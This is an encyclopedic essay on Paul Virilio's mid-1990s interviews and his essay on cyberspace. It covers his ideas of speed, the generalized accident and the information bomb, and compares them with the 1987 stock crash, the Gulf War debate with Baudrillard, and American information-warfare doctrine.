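# Paul Virilio's mid-1990s CTheory texts on cyberspace and information war

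## What Virilio said in the mid-1990s, where and to whom

Paul Virilio (1932–2018) was a French urbanist and theorist of technology who studied how cities, politics and war change as people, weapons and messages move faster. In the mid-1990s, while the Internet was opening to the general public, he warned in several interviews and one essay that instant worldwide communication would bring a new kind of accident and a new kind of war. The online journal CTheory published most of these texts in English. It apparently did not publish one of the best known, though readers often attribute that text to the journal.

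Virilio traced his ideas to his childhood in Nantes, in western France, where he arrived as an evacuee in 1939. "War was my university," he told James Der Derian, an American scholar of international relations. He remembered hearing on the radio that the Germans were in Orléans and, ten minutes later, hearing them in the street outside. Later, American and British bombers razed the city, which had seemed to him as permanent as the Alps. *Beyond Postmodernism?*, by the British sociologist John Armitage, describes his later career. Virilio made stained glass, for a time alongside Matisse, and studied philosophy with Maurice Merleau-Ponty. In 1958 he began studying the Atlantic Wall, the 15,000 bunkers that Nazi Germany had built along the French coast. He had no training as an architect, but after the revolt of May 1968 the students of the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris nominated him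 as professor. He published *Speed and Politics* in 1977. None of this work involved building or running a computer network. When the journalist David Dufresne (1999) interviewed him in *Cyberesistance Fighter*, Virilio used the Internet only occasionally and said he preferred to keep his distance.

Arthur and Marilouise Kroker edited CTheory from Montreal. In *Digital Delirium*, a book drawn largely from the journal, Kroker and Kroker (1997) describe it as a website combined with a plain-text mailing list, so readers also received articles by email. Its authors included the philosophers Jean Baudrillard and Slavoj Žižek and the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, and the Krokers wrote that it also brought together engineers, artists and entrepreneurs. The journal was sympathetic to Virilio, and a line in the Krokers' introduction to the book, "Today, things have speeded up to inertia",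 sounds like his own writing.

The Web was barely known. A graduate student who posted a seminar summary of Virilio's translated books in 1994 briefly became one of the online "experts" on him, according to the reminiscence that now heads Libertarian Labyrinth's *Dromologies* (1994). Politicians and telephone companies were promising an "information superhighway", a high-capacity network that would carry video, calls and data into every home. Existing networks were slow and awkward. *Building the Open Road*, a proposal from the early 1990s for a public network in the United States, includes complaints about bouncing messages and headers that "look like gibberish"; Elon University keeps extracts from it and from Virilio in a database of early predictions about the Internet. Virilio was therefore writing largely about a network that did not yet exist. The war he had in mind had taken place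 in early 1991, when a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait and the news channel CNN showed the fighting live.

### Dromology, real time and global time

Dromology, from the Greek word for a race, is Virilio's name for the study of speed and its effects on society, politics and war. If a new railway line cuts the journey between two cities from two hours to forty minutes, people start to live in one and work in the other, rents rise near the station, and local shops lose customers to the bigger city. Faster travel causes all of this without any change to the map. Virilio read history in this way. According to Armitage, he held that the fortified city of feudal Europe disappeared because weapons became faster and easier to move, which turned siege warfare into a war of movement. Virilio explained the end of feudalism by military technology, whereas Marx explained it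 by economics. He thought that speed needed a political economy of its own, but not that it had replaced wealth as a source of power.

Real time is transmission so fast that sending and receiving seem simultaneous, as in a telephone call but not a letter. Virilio made the same contrast to Der Derian when he said that writing always belongs to "deferred time", unlike the live image on a screen. The term rests on a distinction between relative speed, that of trains and aircraft, and absolute speed, that of electromagnetic waves. *¡Alerta en el ciberespacio!*, the Spanish translation of Virilio's 1995 essay, describes three barriers. Supersonic aircraft broke the sound barrier, and the rockets that took men to the Moon broke the heat barrier. Nobody can break the third, the speed of light, but Virilio thought societies had reached it with electronic communication. He concluded that real time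 now counts for more than "real space", his term for geography and distance, and quoted a mobile phone advertisement's claim that the Earth had never been so small. His conclusion holds for messages but is much weaker for anything with weight, since a parcel from Tokyo still has to cross the distance.

Real time connects two places instantly. Virilio expected that once every place had such a connection, they would all share a single present, which he called global time. When a football final kicks off in Madrid, a fan in Seoul gets up at four in the morning to watch it, and for two hours Madrid's time matters more to that fan than Seoul's. Virilio thought that this was becoming the general condition. He wrote in the essay that history had until then taken place in the local times of cities, regions and nations, and that a universal time had existed only in astronomy. In the English version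 that Elon University quotes, the new global time "prefigures a new form of tyranny". Speaking to the media theorist Derrick de Kerckhove, he called it "world time" and said that it was replacing the local times of regions.

### The texts and their publication

The earliest of the texts, *Cyberwar, God And Television*, is dated 21 October 1994. It is an interview with Virilio that Louise Wilson, a British artist living in Montreal, conducted for CTheory. She told him at the outset that she came to his work as a visual artist, which helps to explain why they talked so much about television, cinema and the body. Magali Fowler and Rania Stesan helped with translation during the conversation, and Gildas Illien then translated the text from French. Virilio mainly argues that virtual reality is an "accident of the real", meaning damage to people's shared sense of reality, and that the Gulf War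 had already shown such damage on the world's screens. Asked how he felt about the day when the virtual would overpower the actual, he answered, "I'm not scared, just interested." The Krokers reprinted the interview in *Digital Delirium* three years later.

"Speed and Information: Cyberspace Alarm!" is an essay with a sharper tone, though people sometimes describe it as another CTheory interview. Virilio wrote it for the French monthly *Le Monde diplomatique*, which published it in August 1995. CTheory's English version followed on 27 August, according to the *Paul Virilio* page of ZKM, the Centre for Art and Media in Karlsruhe. Virilio was responding to the building of the information superhighways, which he saw multinational companies rushing to complete. He argued that instant networks would disorient people, weaken representative democracy and prepare a "generalized accident", one that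 happens everywhere at once. The extracts at Elon University name no translator.

Within months, the British journal *Radical Philosophy* published a second English version, *Red alert in cyberspace!*, as a commentary in its November/December 1995 issue. Oscar López's Spanish translation appeared in a journal of the Universidad Nacional in Manizales, Colombia. The anthology *Reading Digital Culture* kept CTheory's title, *Speed and information*, when it reprinted the text on five pages in 2001.

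CTheory published a second conversation, *The Silence of the Lambs* (Oliveira and Virilio, 1996), on 12 June 1996. Carlos Oliveira interviewed Virilio, and the piece was number 1.7 in a special series called Global Algorithm.

Der Derian's interview has the most complicated publication history. *Wired*, the San Francisco magazine of digital culture, ran a shortened version in May 1996. The longer text appeared in 1997 in *SPEED*, an online journal based in the art department of the University of California, Santa Barbara. It was part of *Paul Virilio*, a special issue devoted entirely to him, with contributions from artists and theorists in at least nine countries. Der Derian translated the interview with Michael Degener and Lauren Osepchuk. He had come across Virilio's work by chance in 1976, at a Paris exhibition of the bunker photographs, and his questions are mostly about war. Virilio's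 answers move from the bombing of Nantes to military satellites, and then to the claim that accidents, once "local", become "global" with information technology. Despite the 1997 date, the interview belongs with the other mid-1990s texts, because *Wired* had already printed part of it in 1996 and Virilio discusses the NATO and United Nations forces in Bosnia as a current matter.

Nothing suggests that CTheory ever carried Der Derian's interview. ZKM links to Wilson's interview, the essay and Oliveira's conversation, but not to Der Derian's interview. Voice of the Shuttle's *Paul Virilio*, a list of links that the literary scholar Alan Liu's team kept at Santa Barbara, assigns Der Derian's interview to *SPEED*, and Wilson's interview and the essay to CTheory. A missing entry proves little by itself, because Voice of the Shuttle leaves out Oliveira's conversation and ZKM leaves out a later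 CTheory interview on the Kosovo war, Armitage's (2000) *CTHEORY Interview with Paul Virilio*. But the attribution to *SPEED* and the 1997 copyright line on the text also suggest that CTheory did not carry Der Derian's interview. The two journals are easy to confuse, since both were online, dealt with theory and technology, and published Virilio.

### How much depends on the translator

All of these texts reached English readers in translation, and the essay shows how much translations can differ. One of its opening sentences is about the victory of real time over distance. In CTheory's version, as Elon University quotes it, real time has primacy "over and above space and surface", and this is "a fait accompli". In *Red alert in cyberspace!* it has primacy "over space", and this is "an accomplished fact". López's Spanish has a single noun, *extensión*, which suggests that the French also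 had one word, meaning expanse or extent, and that CTheory's translator rendered it as two. All three versions make the same claim, but a critic who had only CTheory's text might base an argument on "surface", which hints at screens, and the French would probably not support it.

Other differences affect the meaning. CTheory's version mentions a "financial bubble", where López has *bomba financiera*, a financial bomb. Bubble is the usual term in economics, so the slip is probably López's, but in an essay about an "information bomb" a reader of the Spanish could easily think it was deliberate. The two versions of the passage on the Pentagon also give different histories of warfare. The English extract at Elon University has three stages: siege, then movement, then a "war of knowledge". López has only two, and the war of knowledge directly replaces a static war, with besieged Sarajevo as the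 example.

Der Derian sometimes put the French word in brackets beside his English, which helps. He translated *intégrisme* as "essentialism", but the word ordinarily means religious fundamentalism, and Virilio later in the same answer compares faith in technology with religious fundamentalism. A reader who missed the bracket might think Virilio was criticizing a philosophical doctrine about essences rather than zealotry.

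## Why Virilio expected a worldwide accident of information networks

Virilio thought of the accident as part of the invention, not as a fault that better design could remove. He told Der Derian that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck, and that he learned more about technology from a sinking ship than from a floating one. He held this view before the Internet opened to the public. Featherstone, in *Speed and Violence*, traces the pairing of technology and accident through three of Virilio's works, the earliest of which, *The Museum of Accidents*, dates from 1989. Virilio told Wilson that he had begun that text by calling for a museum where people could look at accidents, and had ended it by deciding that television already was one.

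In the mid-1990s he applied the idea to networks. He never laid the argument out in order, but the essay and the interviews contain all of its parts:

1. Every technique brings its own accident. Ships brought shipwrecks, trains brought derailments, and nuclear power brought the meltdown at Chernobyl.
2. An accident reaches as far as its technique. A ship or a train is in one place, so its accident is local.
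3. Information networks reach everywhere at once.
4. The accident of information networks will therefore have no local boundary.

Virilio's name for this is the generalized accident. Der Derian's translation has "general accident", and some of his other works have "integral accident".

The claim about reach is the weakest. It is false if it means that an accident spreads as far as the technology behind it. Lyon and Osaka both have railways, but a derailment in Lyon does not stop the trains in Osaka. Chernobyl, one of Virilio's own examples, involved a single reactor, yet its fallout drifted across Europe. The claim is stronger if it is about how damage spreads. A shipwreck does not spread through the sea to other ships, but a network can transmit a fault along the same lines as a correct message, and just as fast. If a bank in Frankfurt sends out a wrong price, every computer that relies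 on the bank may have it within a second. Virilio does not put it like this, but this reading gives him a good reason to think that a network accident would differ from a shipwreck in kind as well as in size.

In the essay, as Elon University quotes it, Virilio admits that nobody has yet seen a generalized accident. He compares it to what Epicurus called "the accident of accidents". Epicurus was describing time, and in Greek philosophy an accident is a property that a thing may have or lack, not a mishap, so the borrowing is partly a pun. It also fits Virilio's view that instant communication had changed time before anything else.

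### Interactivity and speed, not computing

In another extract from the essay at Elon University, Virilio writes that the risk lies in "the absolute velocity of electronic data". He blames interactivity, the two-way exchange that begins when computers communicate, rather than computing itself ("Computer science is not the problem"). He thought nobody yet fully knew the potential of interactivity.

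If the payroll program on an office computer with no outside connection has an error, five hundred people get the wrong pay, and a clerk corrects it the next week. If the computer is instead connected to the employees' banks, the banks to a credit agency and the agency to lenders, each machine acts on what it receives and sends its own result onward, perhaps back to where the error began. Engineers use the term "feedback" for output that returns as input. Because the network is fast, the clerk no longer has a week to notice the error. Virilio was worried by this combination of speed and two-way exchange, which letters lack because they are slow and radio broadcasts lack because they are one-way.

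He made the same point a few years later in *Interview + Glossary with Virilio* (Futoransky, 1999), a conversation for the Spanish magazine *Ajoblanco* that is available online in a rough English translation. He said the threat was the immediacy of information rather than information itself, because worldwide interactivity produced a feedback effect that he found terrifying. He also said that he was not against technology and did not want to bring back the wheelbarrow, but he objected to the promises made about technology. He recalled that people had once said railways would create a universal democracy, and that in the First World War the trains carried German troops to the front.

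### The stock market crash of 1987

Virilio gave Der Derian one concrete example, "the stock market crash on Wall Street", which he attributed to program trading. He gave no date, but he must have meant 19 October 1987. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 508 points that day, or 22.6 percent, far more than on the worst day of 1929.

In program trading, computers send in orders for a whole basket of shares at once. It did the most harm when combined with portfolio insurance, in which large funds tried to limit their losses by following a formula that required them to sell as prices fell.

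In a simplified version, suppose the managers of a $100 million fund want to keep it from ever dropping below $80 million. They keep three times the $20 million difference, or $60 million, in shares and the other $40 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10 percent, the shares are worth $54 million and the whole fund $94 million. The difference is now $14 million, so the fund may hold only $42 million in shares and has to sell $12 million worth. If prices fall by another 10 percent, it has to sell a further $8.4 million.

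Selling as prices fall is prudent for one fund, but when many large funds do it together, their sales push prices down further and oblige them all to sell again. In 1987 this loop ran between Chicago and New York. The funds mostly sold index futures (contracts on the later value of a share index) in Chicago, because this was quicker than selling hundreds of separate shares. Their sales pushed the price of the futures below that of the shares in New York. To profit from the gap, other traders used computers to send orders to buy the cheaper futures and sell the shares. This lowered share prices in New York, and the funds' formulas then required more sales in Chicago.

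The presidential task force that investigated the crash, led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady, laid much of the blame on selling of this kind. Economists still dispute how much of the fall it explains. Share prices in London and Sydney collapsed in the same week, though portfolio insurance was much rarer there. Some trading was also far slower than the speed of light, and the delays made things worse. Brokers in Chicago still shouted futures orders across a trading floor, and in New York the machines that printed orders fell so far behind that many investors sold without knowing the current price.

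The crash still fits Virilio's argument better than a shipwreck does. It was a fall in prices, with no wreckage and no single site, and it spread through the connections between markets. Virilio told Futoransky that one market pushes the next one down, and that automatic price quotation makes the fall instantaneous and worldwide. He called this "systemic risk", a term economists also use for the danger that one failure will bring down a whole financial system.

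But the crash did limited damage. The next morning the US Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with money, and within two years the Dow was back at its earlier peak. Trains and telephones kept working. Virilio told Der Derian that the crash was the only point of comparison for the new type of accident, but that the analogy was "not sufficient". He did not say what it lacked. He probably meant that the real accident would be larger and stranger, but this left him without an example he considered adequate. The essay does not provide a better one. It mentions the "financial bubble", a phrase that made Virilio think of a cloud and then of the cloud from Chernobyl, but that association does not explain how a failure would spread.

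### The accident of the real

Virilio used "accident" for the kind of failure described so far, which spreads through connected systems, but also for damage to people's sense of what is real. He often moved between these quite different meanings without warning. The glossary printed with Futoransky's interview, which the website presents as Virilio's own definitions, includes both under "cyberbomb". The entry describes a bomb that destroys the principles of reality and rebuilds it, then adds that interactivity might allow chain reactions of catastrophes.

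A worldwide network failure and a widespread loss of the sense of reality can happen separately, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Every stock exchange in the world could fail on the same afternoon while everyone understood what was going on, and a whole population could lose its sense of reality in front of its screens without a single computer breaking down. Live television, which Virilio blamed for damaging the sense of reality during the Gulf War, is barely interactive.

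Virilio explained the accident of the real to Wilson using the objects on the table. A real glass can fall and break. Someone wearing a data glove, which tracks the hand and can simulate touch, could also pick up a virtual glass. Nothing breaks, but Virilio thought the real glass had lost something because it was now one of two. In his view, the accident had moved from matter into "light" and images. As translated, the passage is muddled because he first says that a dropped glass has itself suffered an accident of its reality. He conceded that the idea was "a little hard to explain".

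His other example is the flight simulator. The United States Air Force built simulators to save fuel, and eventually counted hours in them as flying hours when it assessed a pilot's experience.

Virilio rejected the word "simulation", which his friend Jean Baudrillard had made famous. Baudrillard argued that in a society saturated with images and models, copies no longer refer to any original, so the distinction between real and fake loses its meaning. Virilio thought the original still existed. A glass on a table was real, a virtual glass was a second reality beside it, and new technology was putting the second in place of the first. He called this "substitution". His argument about an accident depends on this difference, because only a reality that still exists can be replaced or damaged, and in Baudrillard's view none was left.

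Virilio was inconsistent about how far the process had gone. He told Wilson that the two worlds coexisted, like the two channels of a stereo recording, and that the day when the virtual became stronger would be "the day of the big accident". But when she asked what would happen once virtual reality had the upper hand, he answered, "It already has." The essay also presents "stereo-reality" as a threat, while the glossary at the end of Futoransky's interview calls it "a desired state".

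Virilio expected the accident to cause a loss of orientation. In a passage that Elon University quotes, he wrote that to exist is to exist here and now, in a particular place. Television and the telephone had let people see and hear at a distance, and cyberspace would also let them touch at a distance, which he called "tele-contact". He thought a person who could touch things on the other side of the world would no longer be sure where "here" was. He predicted a "mental concussion", and told Wilson it would be like the madness of a man who believes he is Napoleon, except that it would affect the whole world at once.

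Other people can tell that the man in this comparison is not Napoleon because they share a reality that he has left. If everybody became disoriented together, it is hard to see who would notice or what evidence could show it. Virilio came close to this problem when he discussed the Global Positioning System, the satellite network used to find a receiver's location. He admired it as a "second watch" that gave place as the first gives time, and he thought it could show people where they were even in the middle of virtual reality. But he added that, although it is easy to know whether one is lost in the Sahara, one cannot even know what it means "to be lost in reality".

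In the essay, Virilio says it is obvious that the loss of orientation will lead to a crisis of democracy, but he does not explain why. He partly explains it in the interview with Futoransky, where he says that democracy is a time for common reflection and that instant networks replace reflection with the conditioned reflex of the opinion poll. This worry is more ordinary than the splitting of reality, and more plausible, because a voter who has ten seconds to answer may answer badly even when they are clear about what is real.

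Virilio later described an accident that could join his two claims, a link missing from the mid-1990s texts. In Virilio and de Kerckhove (2004), *A conversation between Paul Virilio and Derrick de Kerckhove*, the "absolute accident" of communication technologies is the perfect synchronization of the world's opinions and emotions. If an alarming picture frightens millions of people in the same minute, they may all do the same thing, such as withdraw their savings. A disturbance of perception would then cause a failure of connected systems.

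### The information bomb

Virilio called both dangers the information bomb. In the essay he explains the term by analogy, saying that real-time interaction is to information what radioactivity is to energy. He told Der Derian instead that interactivity is to real space what radioactivity is to the atmosphere. The first version suggests an explosion, which roughly matches the spreading failure. The second suggests slow contamination, which is closer to the damage to people's sense of place. He used it while predicting that future generations would feel imprisoned in a world that fast communication had made too small.

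The first version is slightly wrong as physics, because a radioactive atom decays by itself, whatever its neighbors do. Virilio needed the chain reaction inside an atomic bomb, where each splitting atom can split others. Whether that reaction grows depends on the average number of further splits that each split causes. If it is 0.9, one split leads to about ten in all and the reaction dies out. If it is 1.1, the reaction grows by a tenth in every round, and by the fiftieth round one split has become more than a hundred. The same arithmetic applies to banks that bring down other banks. It supports Virilio by showing how a small increase in connection could turn a contained failure into an uncontained one, but it also shows that connection alone is not enough to cause an uncontained failure.

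Virilio wrote that the bomb would disintegrate "the very people of which our societies consist", and that this was already visible in mass unemployment, "wired jobs" and the relocation of companies. These are weak evidence, because unemployment has many causes and companies moved factories abroad long before the Internet. In *The Theorist of Speed*, a review of Virilio's later book on the subject, Armitage describes different effects, with screens displacing conversation and human conflicts speeding up.

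The essay also proposes a "societal" deterrence suited to the twenty-first century. Virilio thought the information bomb would require a policy of deterrence, as the atomic bomb quickly had, but he did not say who would carry it out or how. The comparison is difficult because nuclear deterrence works by threatening an enemy who can decide not to attack, and nobody can threaten an accident. The proposal makes more sense if "deterrence" means prevention in general, through laws, habits or limits on speed, and the confusion may come partly from the French *dissuasion*. When Virilio later discussed the Kosovo war with Armitage, he described the second deterrence as one that states based on the information bomb, no longer as a protection against it.

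Virilio credited the idea of the bomb to Albert Einstein, but his accounts of the remark differ. In 1994 he told Wilson that Einstein used to speak of three bombs, the atomic bomb, the computer bomb and the demographic bomb, meaning population growth. In the 1995 essay he wrote that Einstein had predicted a "second bomb" in the 1950s. In Futoransky's 1999 interview he again spoke of three bombs, and said Einstein mentioned them in the late 1950s, shortly before his death. That date is impossible because Einstein died in April 1955, though the mistake may be the translator's.

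Virilio gives no source in any of these places. A few searches in English and French turned up no text by Einstein that contains the remark. Ruling it out would require checking his collected writings and letters, and he may have said it in a conversation that someone else passed on. Later writers have repeated the attribution. *Of Slowness in the Age of Speed*, for example, credits Einstein with the expression "information bomb" itself. Until someone finds a source, it is safer to treat the phrase as Virilio's. This does not weaken Virilio's argument, since Einstein's authority in physics would not make him an authority on computer networks.

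### From a possible accident to a likely one

Once the claim about reach is corrected, Virilio's four steps support the conclusion that if networks can fail and a fault can travel wherever the network goes, a failure could spread beyond any local boundary. People who were promising an information superhighway in 1995 seldom mentioned this possibility, and Virilio was right to raise it.

The steps do not show that such an accident is likely or near. Inventing the ship invents the shipwreck only in the sense of making it possible. Most voyages end in port, and the frequency of wrecks depends on hulls, charts, weather and crews, which nobody can deduce from the idea of a ship. For networks, the risk depends on how often parts fail, how many other parts each failure brings down, and whether anyone can break the connection in time. Virilio estimated none of these and set no date for the accident,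 so he gave no support for his fourth step, which moves from the claim that the accident can happen to the claim that it will.

A loop of automatic selling, like the one associated with the crash of 1987, can continue only while the market is open. In 1988 the American exchanges adopted rules to halt trading temporarily after a very large fall, so that people could find out what was happening before they sold again. Such a pause restores some of the delay that Virilio thought real time had abolished.

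## What Virilio said about cyberwar and information war

Virilio had been writing about war for much longer than about networks. His main idea about war was the logistics of perception, which he developed in his 1984 book *War and Cinema*. He argued that armies must supply troops with sight as well as fuel, food and ammunition, because soldiers who cannot find the enemy cannot use their weapons. Most of what he said about cyberwar ten years later follows from this idea.

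Virilio gave Der Derian a short history of how the battlefield grew. Commanders first watched from hills, towers and castle walls, and later through telescopes, so a battlefield was about as big as the area someone could see from its highest point. Aircraft raised that viewpoint, and in the Second World War bomber crews could look down on cities all over Europe, and the cities became part of the battlefield. Reconnaissance satellites and video then moved it into orbit, and Virilio concluded that every war now involved the whole planet.

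Virilio's claim that the battlefield and the field of view grow together is a little too simple. By 1916 heavy guns were hitting targets miles beyond their crews' sight. But the crews relied on observers in balloons and aircraft to report where the shells landed, and a gun without an observer wasted much of its ammunition. This supports Virilio's other claim, that sight is a military supply.

### The Gulf War and the dispute with Baudrillard

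Virilio told Wilson that the Gulf War was "extremely local in space, but global in time". Nearly all the fighting took place in and around Iraq and Kuwait, but the information used in it traveled much farther. When Iraq fired a Scud missile at Saudi Arabia, an American satellite detected the heat of the launch, staff in Colorado assessed the signal, and a warning went back to the Gulf, all within the few minutes of the missile's flight. The United States needed global surveillance equipment to win a regional war, which is why Virilio called the conflict a "world war in miniature". He exaggerated when he told Der Derian that the Pentagon commanded the Patriot missiles fired at the Scuds. Crews in the region launched them using their own radar.

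The war was also global in time because of television. Film from Vietnam had often reached American viewers a day or more late. In 1991 people in Paris and Tokyo watched the bombing of Baghdad live, and so did the governments fighting the war. Virilio thought all future wars would be watched live. He then drew the much stronger conclusion that the war had been won or lost on the screen, not on the ground.

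In both interviews Virilio disagreed with Baudrillard, whose *The Gulf War Did Not Take Place* (1995) collects, in English translation, three essays written before, during and after the fighting. Baudrillard published the first in the newspaper *Libération* on 4 January 1991, less than two weeks before the bombing began, and predicted in its title that the war would not take place. He reasoned that decades of nuclear deterrence had left the Western powers unable to fight a war in the old sense, in which two sides meet and either may lose. They could only threaten, simulate and broadcast one. He kept to this position after the bombing, arguing that it had been a programmed operation against an enemy who hardly engaged, and that viewers knew it only through images that anyone could interpret as they liked.

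Paul Patton, who translated Baudrillard, recalls a moment that fits the argument. CNN went live to a group of reporters in the Gulf, who admitted they were watching CNN to find out what was going on.

Virilio told Der Derian that his friend's claim was "negational". The French word may have been *négationniste*, which usually describes Holocaust deniers. If so, the charge was harsher than it sounds in English. He told Wilson more mildly that the war might not have occurred in global space but had occurred in global time.

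Baudrillard's and Virilio's views were closer than this suggests. Baudrillard did not deny that bombs fell, and Virilio said that the war took place in "the artifice of television" much more than on the battlefield. Virilio also called it a war "without many deaths". Patton cites official estimates of about 100,000 people killed directly, and although many later estimates are much lower, most are still in the tens of thousands. Virilio seems to have accepted the clean war that the Pentagon presented on television, even though he warned others about it.

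Still, his account explains more than Baudrillard's. According to Patton, film of the bombing of Iraqi troops as they fled Kuwait was fundamental to the decision to end the war, because officials feared its effect on the public. If so, events on the ground produced images that then changed what happened on the ground. That is much easier to describe if there are two connected realities, as Virilio thought, than if the war existed only as images.

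### Bosnia, where the terrain still mattered

Der Derian asked how the war in Bosnia differed from the Gulf War, and Virilio's answer limits his theory. He said Iraq's desert was "like billiards, like the sea", open, flat and easy to watch from above. Bosnia was mountainous and broken up, and its people fought as guerrillas, so an operation like Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, would not work there. Yugoslavia had also prepared for an invasion by distributing weapons across the country, keeping only the tanks in city barracks, so people everywhere had weapons when the state fell apart.

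Virilio distinguished geopolitical war from geostrategic war. A geopolitical war is a fight for sites and cities, as in the time of Thucydides or Caesar. A geostrategic war depends on a technology that commands a large space, first ships and then aircraft and satellites. He considered the war in Bosnia geopolitical, and he thought Western governments feared it because they saw it as a Vietnam or an Afghanistan in Europe.

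Virilio's answer implies that instant information gives an army an enormous advantage where the ground is open and the enemy has few places to hide. This is a more modest claim than that real time has overcome real space, which would have made mountains matter less. He still thought the media were as important in Bosnia as in the Gulf, and even said that the war would not have taken place without television, because the call to arms came through it. Nationalist broadcasts certainly spread fear and hatred, but Yugoslavia also had a collapsing economy and leaders who wanted territory, so we can't know whether the war would have happened without television.

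The peace talks at Dayton, Ohio, in November 1995 would have interested Virilio because the delegates used a virtual landscape to help divide a real one. American negotiators brought a computer simulation that let the delegates "fly" over the disputed valleys, and used it in working out a land corridor to the town of Goražde.

### The "war of knowledge" and the new complex

In the extract of his 1995 essay at Elon University, Virilio reports the Pentagon as saying that a "war of knowledge" might supersede the war of movement, just as the war of movement had superseded the siege. In a siege, an army surrounds a city and waits, while in a war of movement it breaks through or goes around. In a war of knowledge, the side that understands the situation better would win, perhaps before the armies met. This idea alarmed Virilio, but he attributed it to American strategists and did not argue that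 they were right. He did accept their sequence enough to call the siege of Sarajevo "outdated" while it was still going on.

Virilio then wrote that a "military-informational complex" was forming. He adapted the phrase from Dwight Eisenhower, who warned Americans as he left office in January 1961 about the influence of the "military-industrial complex", the combination of large armed forces and a permanent arms industry. As evidence of the new complex, Virilio named Ross Perot, the businessman who had run for president in 1992 promising televised "electronic town halls", and Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House of Representatives. He found their talk of "virtual democracy" close to religious mysticism and feared that it would turn cybernetics, the science of control through feedback, into a social policy.

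Eisenhower's warning described an interest shared by generals, who wanted weapons, and companies, which wanted contracts. Virilio did not say who would profit from the new complex or how, and the enthusiasm of two politicians is not enough to constitute such a complex.

Better evidence appeared six months later in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Command and Control Warfare (C2W)* (1996), an official guide for the American armed forces. *Joint Doctrine* described civilian and military networks as "inextricably intertwined" and predicted that they would become more so. It also reprinted a story from a speech Gingrich gave at the National Defense University in May 1995. At Arnhem in 1944, British paratroopers with useless radios were cut off from a relief force a few miles away. Gingrich said that Dutch resistance members in the same town were calling their colleagues near that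 force by ordinary telephone, but no paratrooper thought to knock on a door and ask to use one. He concluded that soldiers should stop treating the civilian network as outside the battlefield. Virilio feared exactly this, though *Joint Doctrine* also stated that protecting civilian networks was outside the military's authority.

Virilio believed that influence ran mainly from the military to civilian life. He told Wilson that military technologies "sketch" the future of civilian life because they are the most advanced. His example was video, which he said the military had developed after the Second World War to control aircraft by radio, twenty years before artists used it. He also claimed that the inventor of television, Vladimir Zworykin, had first wanted to put cameras on rockets. This is a poor example, because Zworykin did much of his work for the Radio Corporation of America, which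 wanted to sell sets and broadcasts. The Internet and GPS are much better examples, since the Pentagon paid for the early development of both. Critics have charged that Virilio judges all technology by its military uses, but here he needs only the weaker claim that armies often pay for a technology before civilians want it.

### The Tofflers and American doctrine

Others were hopeful about the same war. In *War and Anti-War* (1993), the American futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler divided history into three waves, agricultural, industrial and informational, and argued that societies make war the way they make wealth. The Independent's review, *Smart armour takes on softskin troops*, called this thesis "shatteringly obvious". Industrial societies had mass production and mass destruction, so the Tofflers expected information societies to fight with precision, propaganda and weapons that disabled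 people without killing them.

They also thought that such societies would not need to seize land by force, as Overton (2023) recalls in an essay for the US Army War College on the book's thirtieth anniversary. Taking a neighbor's fields makes a farming state richer, but a state that lives from software and finance gains little from them and may destroy what it wanted.

The Tofflers recognized the dangers. In a 1993 interview with *Wired*, quoted at Elon University, Alvin Toffler warned that a small input of information could neutralize an enormous investment, and told readers to think of a very smart hacker in Tehran. Virilio would have agreed. But the Tofflers thought knowledge could replace violence, whereas Virilio thought it would extend military power to everything armies could see.

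American doctrine was changing at the same time. *Command and Control Warfare* (1993), a Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum that drew on the Gulf War, called for cutting enemy commanders off from their troops by combining secrecy, deception, psychological operations, electronic warfare and physical destruction. The doctrine concerned armies in the field. An air force might jam a headquarters' radios, send it false signals and then bomb it.

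The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined information warfare much more broadly in their 1996 guide, as any action to gain "information superiority" by affecting an adversary's information, processes, systems and computer networks while defending one's own. The attack on command became one part of this. In the guide, the word "warfare" did not limit the term to a military conflict, "declared or otherwise", so tampering with another country's railway computers in peacetime could count.

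Part of the three-year shift from the battlefield to society was a change in what the Pentagon was willing to publish. Stein (1998) points out in *Information Warfare* that the narrow definition of 1993 already referred to a broader concept of information warfare, in a December 1992 directive that was still top secret. Stein, who taught at the US Air War College, also reports that officers had found the 1993 version too narrow. So Virilio was publicly describing the broader idea before the Pentagon publicly defined it, although strategists had been working on it for several years.

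Stein's account of Air Force thinking comes closest to Virilio. Many American officers used a model by the fighter pilot John Boyd, in which anyone in a conflict repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Jamming a radar attacks observation. Some Air Force writers wanted to attack orientation, the step at which people or machines make sense of what they have observed. Stein's simple example is a virus in the computer of an anti-aircraft gun that makes the shells go twenty meters too high while everything seems to work. A more ambitious attack would change how a country's leaders interpret events. Virilio had told Wilson that people were losing their orientation, and he feared this as an accident, whereas these officers were considering causing it deliberately as a form of attack.

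### What information war kills

Michael Geyer, a historian of Germany and its wars, wrote *Electronic Ways of Death* for the 1998 Ars Electronica festival in Linz. In it, Geyer (1998) quotes Virilio's remark to Wilson that "all military technologies reduce the world to nothing" and takes it as a warning of total subjugation. This is a fair reading, because Virilio went on to speak of a will to shrink the world until someone could possess it. Geyer then contrasts this warning with the Tofflers' promise of reduced violence and asks what information war threatens to kill.

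His first answer is people, in large numbers. Networks let a few soldiers on the ground direct distant weapons against an enemy they never meet. Geyer argues that the real advance is in the ability to deliver violence, even though precision looks like restraint. The enemy is reduced to data from one's own sensors and has no chance to reply, and he thinks such closed systems tend to be extremely violent.

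Geyer's second answer is closer to Virilio's. Some American strategists hoped to attack the beliefs and shared memory by which a society understands itself. Geyer calls this a war on people's "sensory habitat", aimed at civilians, and even "post-modern genocide", though he concedes that it may be a fantasy. "Genocide" is too strong a word for something nobody had done. His best evidence is a thirty-second video of a dead American soldier being dragged through the streets in Somalia, which he says was enough to end the American operation there. But the video had its effect because eighteen Americans had died in the battle in Mogadishu, so it does not show that images can replace force.

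Geyer also noticed a danger that Virilio missed. Once officials describe hackers as a threat to national security, they may treat them as wartime enemies, who do not have the right to a trial that a bank robber has.

*The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, Armitage's 2000 CTheory interview with Virilio about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, covers several of these themes. Virilio said the Kosovo war had bypassed territory almost completely, since NATO fought from the air with the help of satellites, and soldiers moved in only afterward. His two examples of attacks on systems were bombs that scattered graphite to shut down Serbia's electricity supply and the removal of Serbian television from a European satellite.

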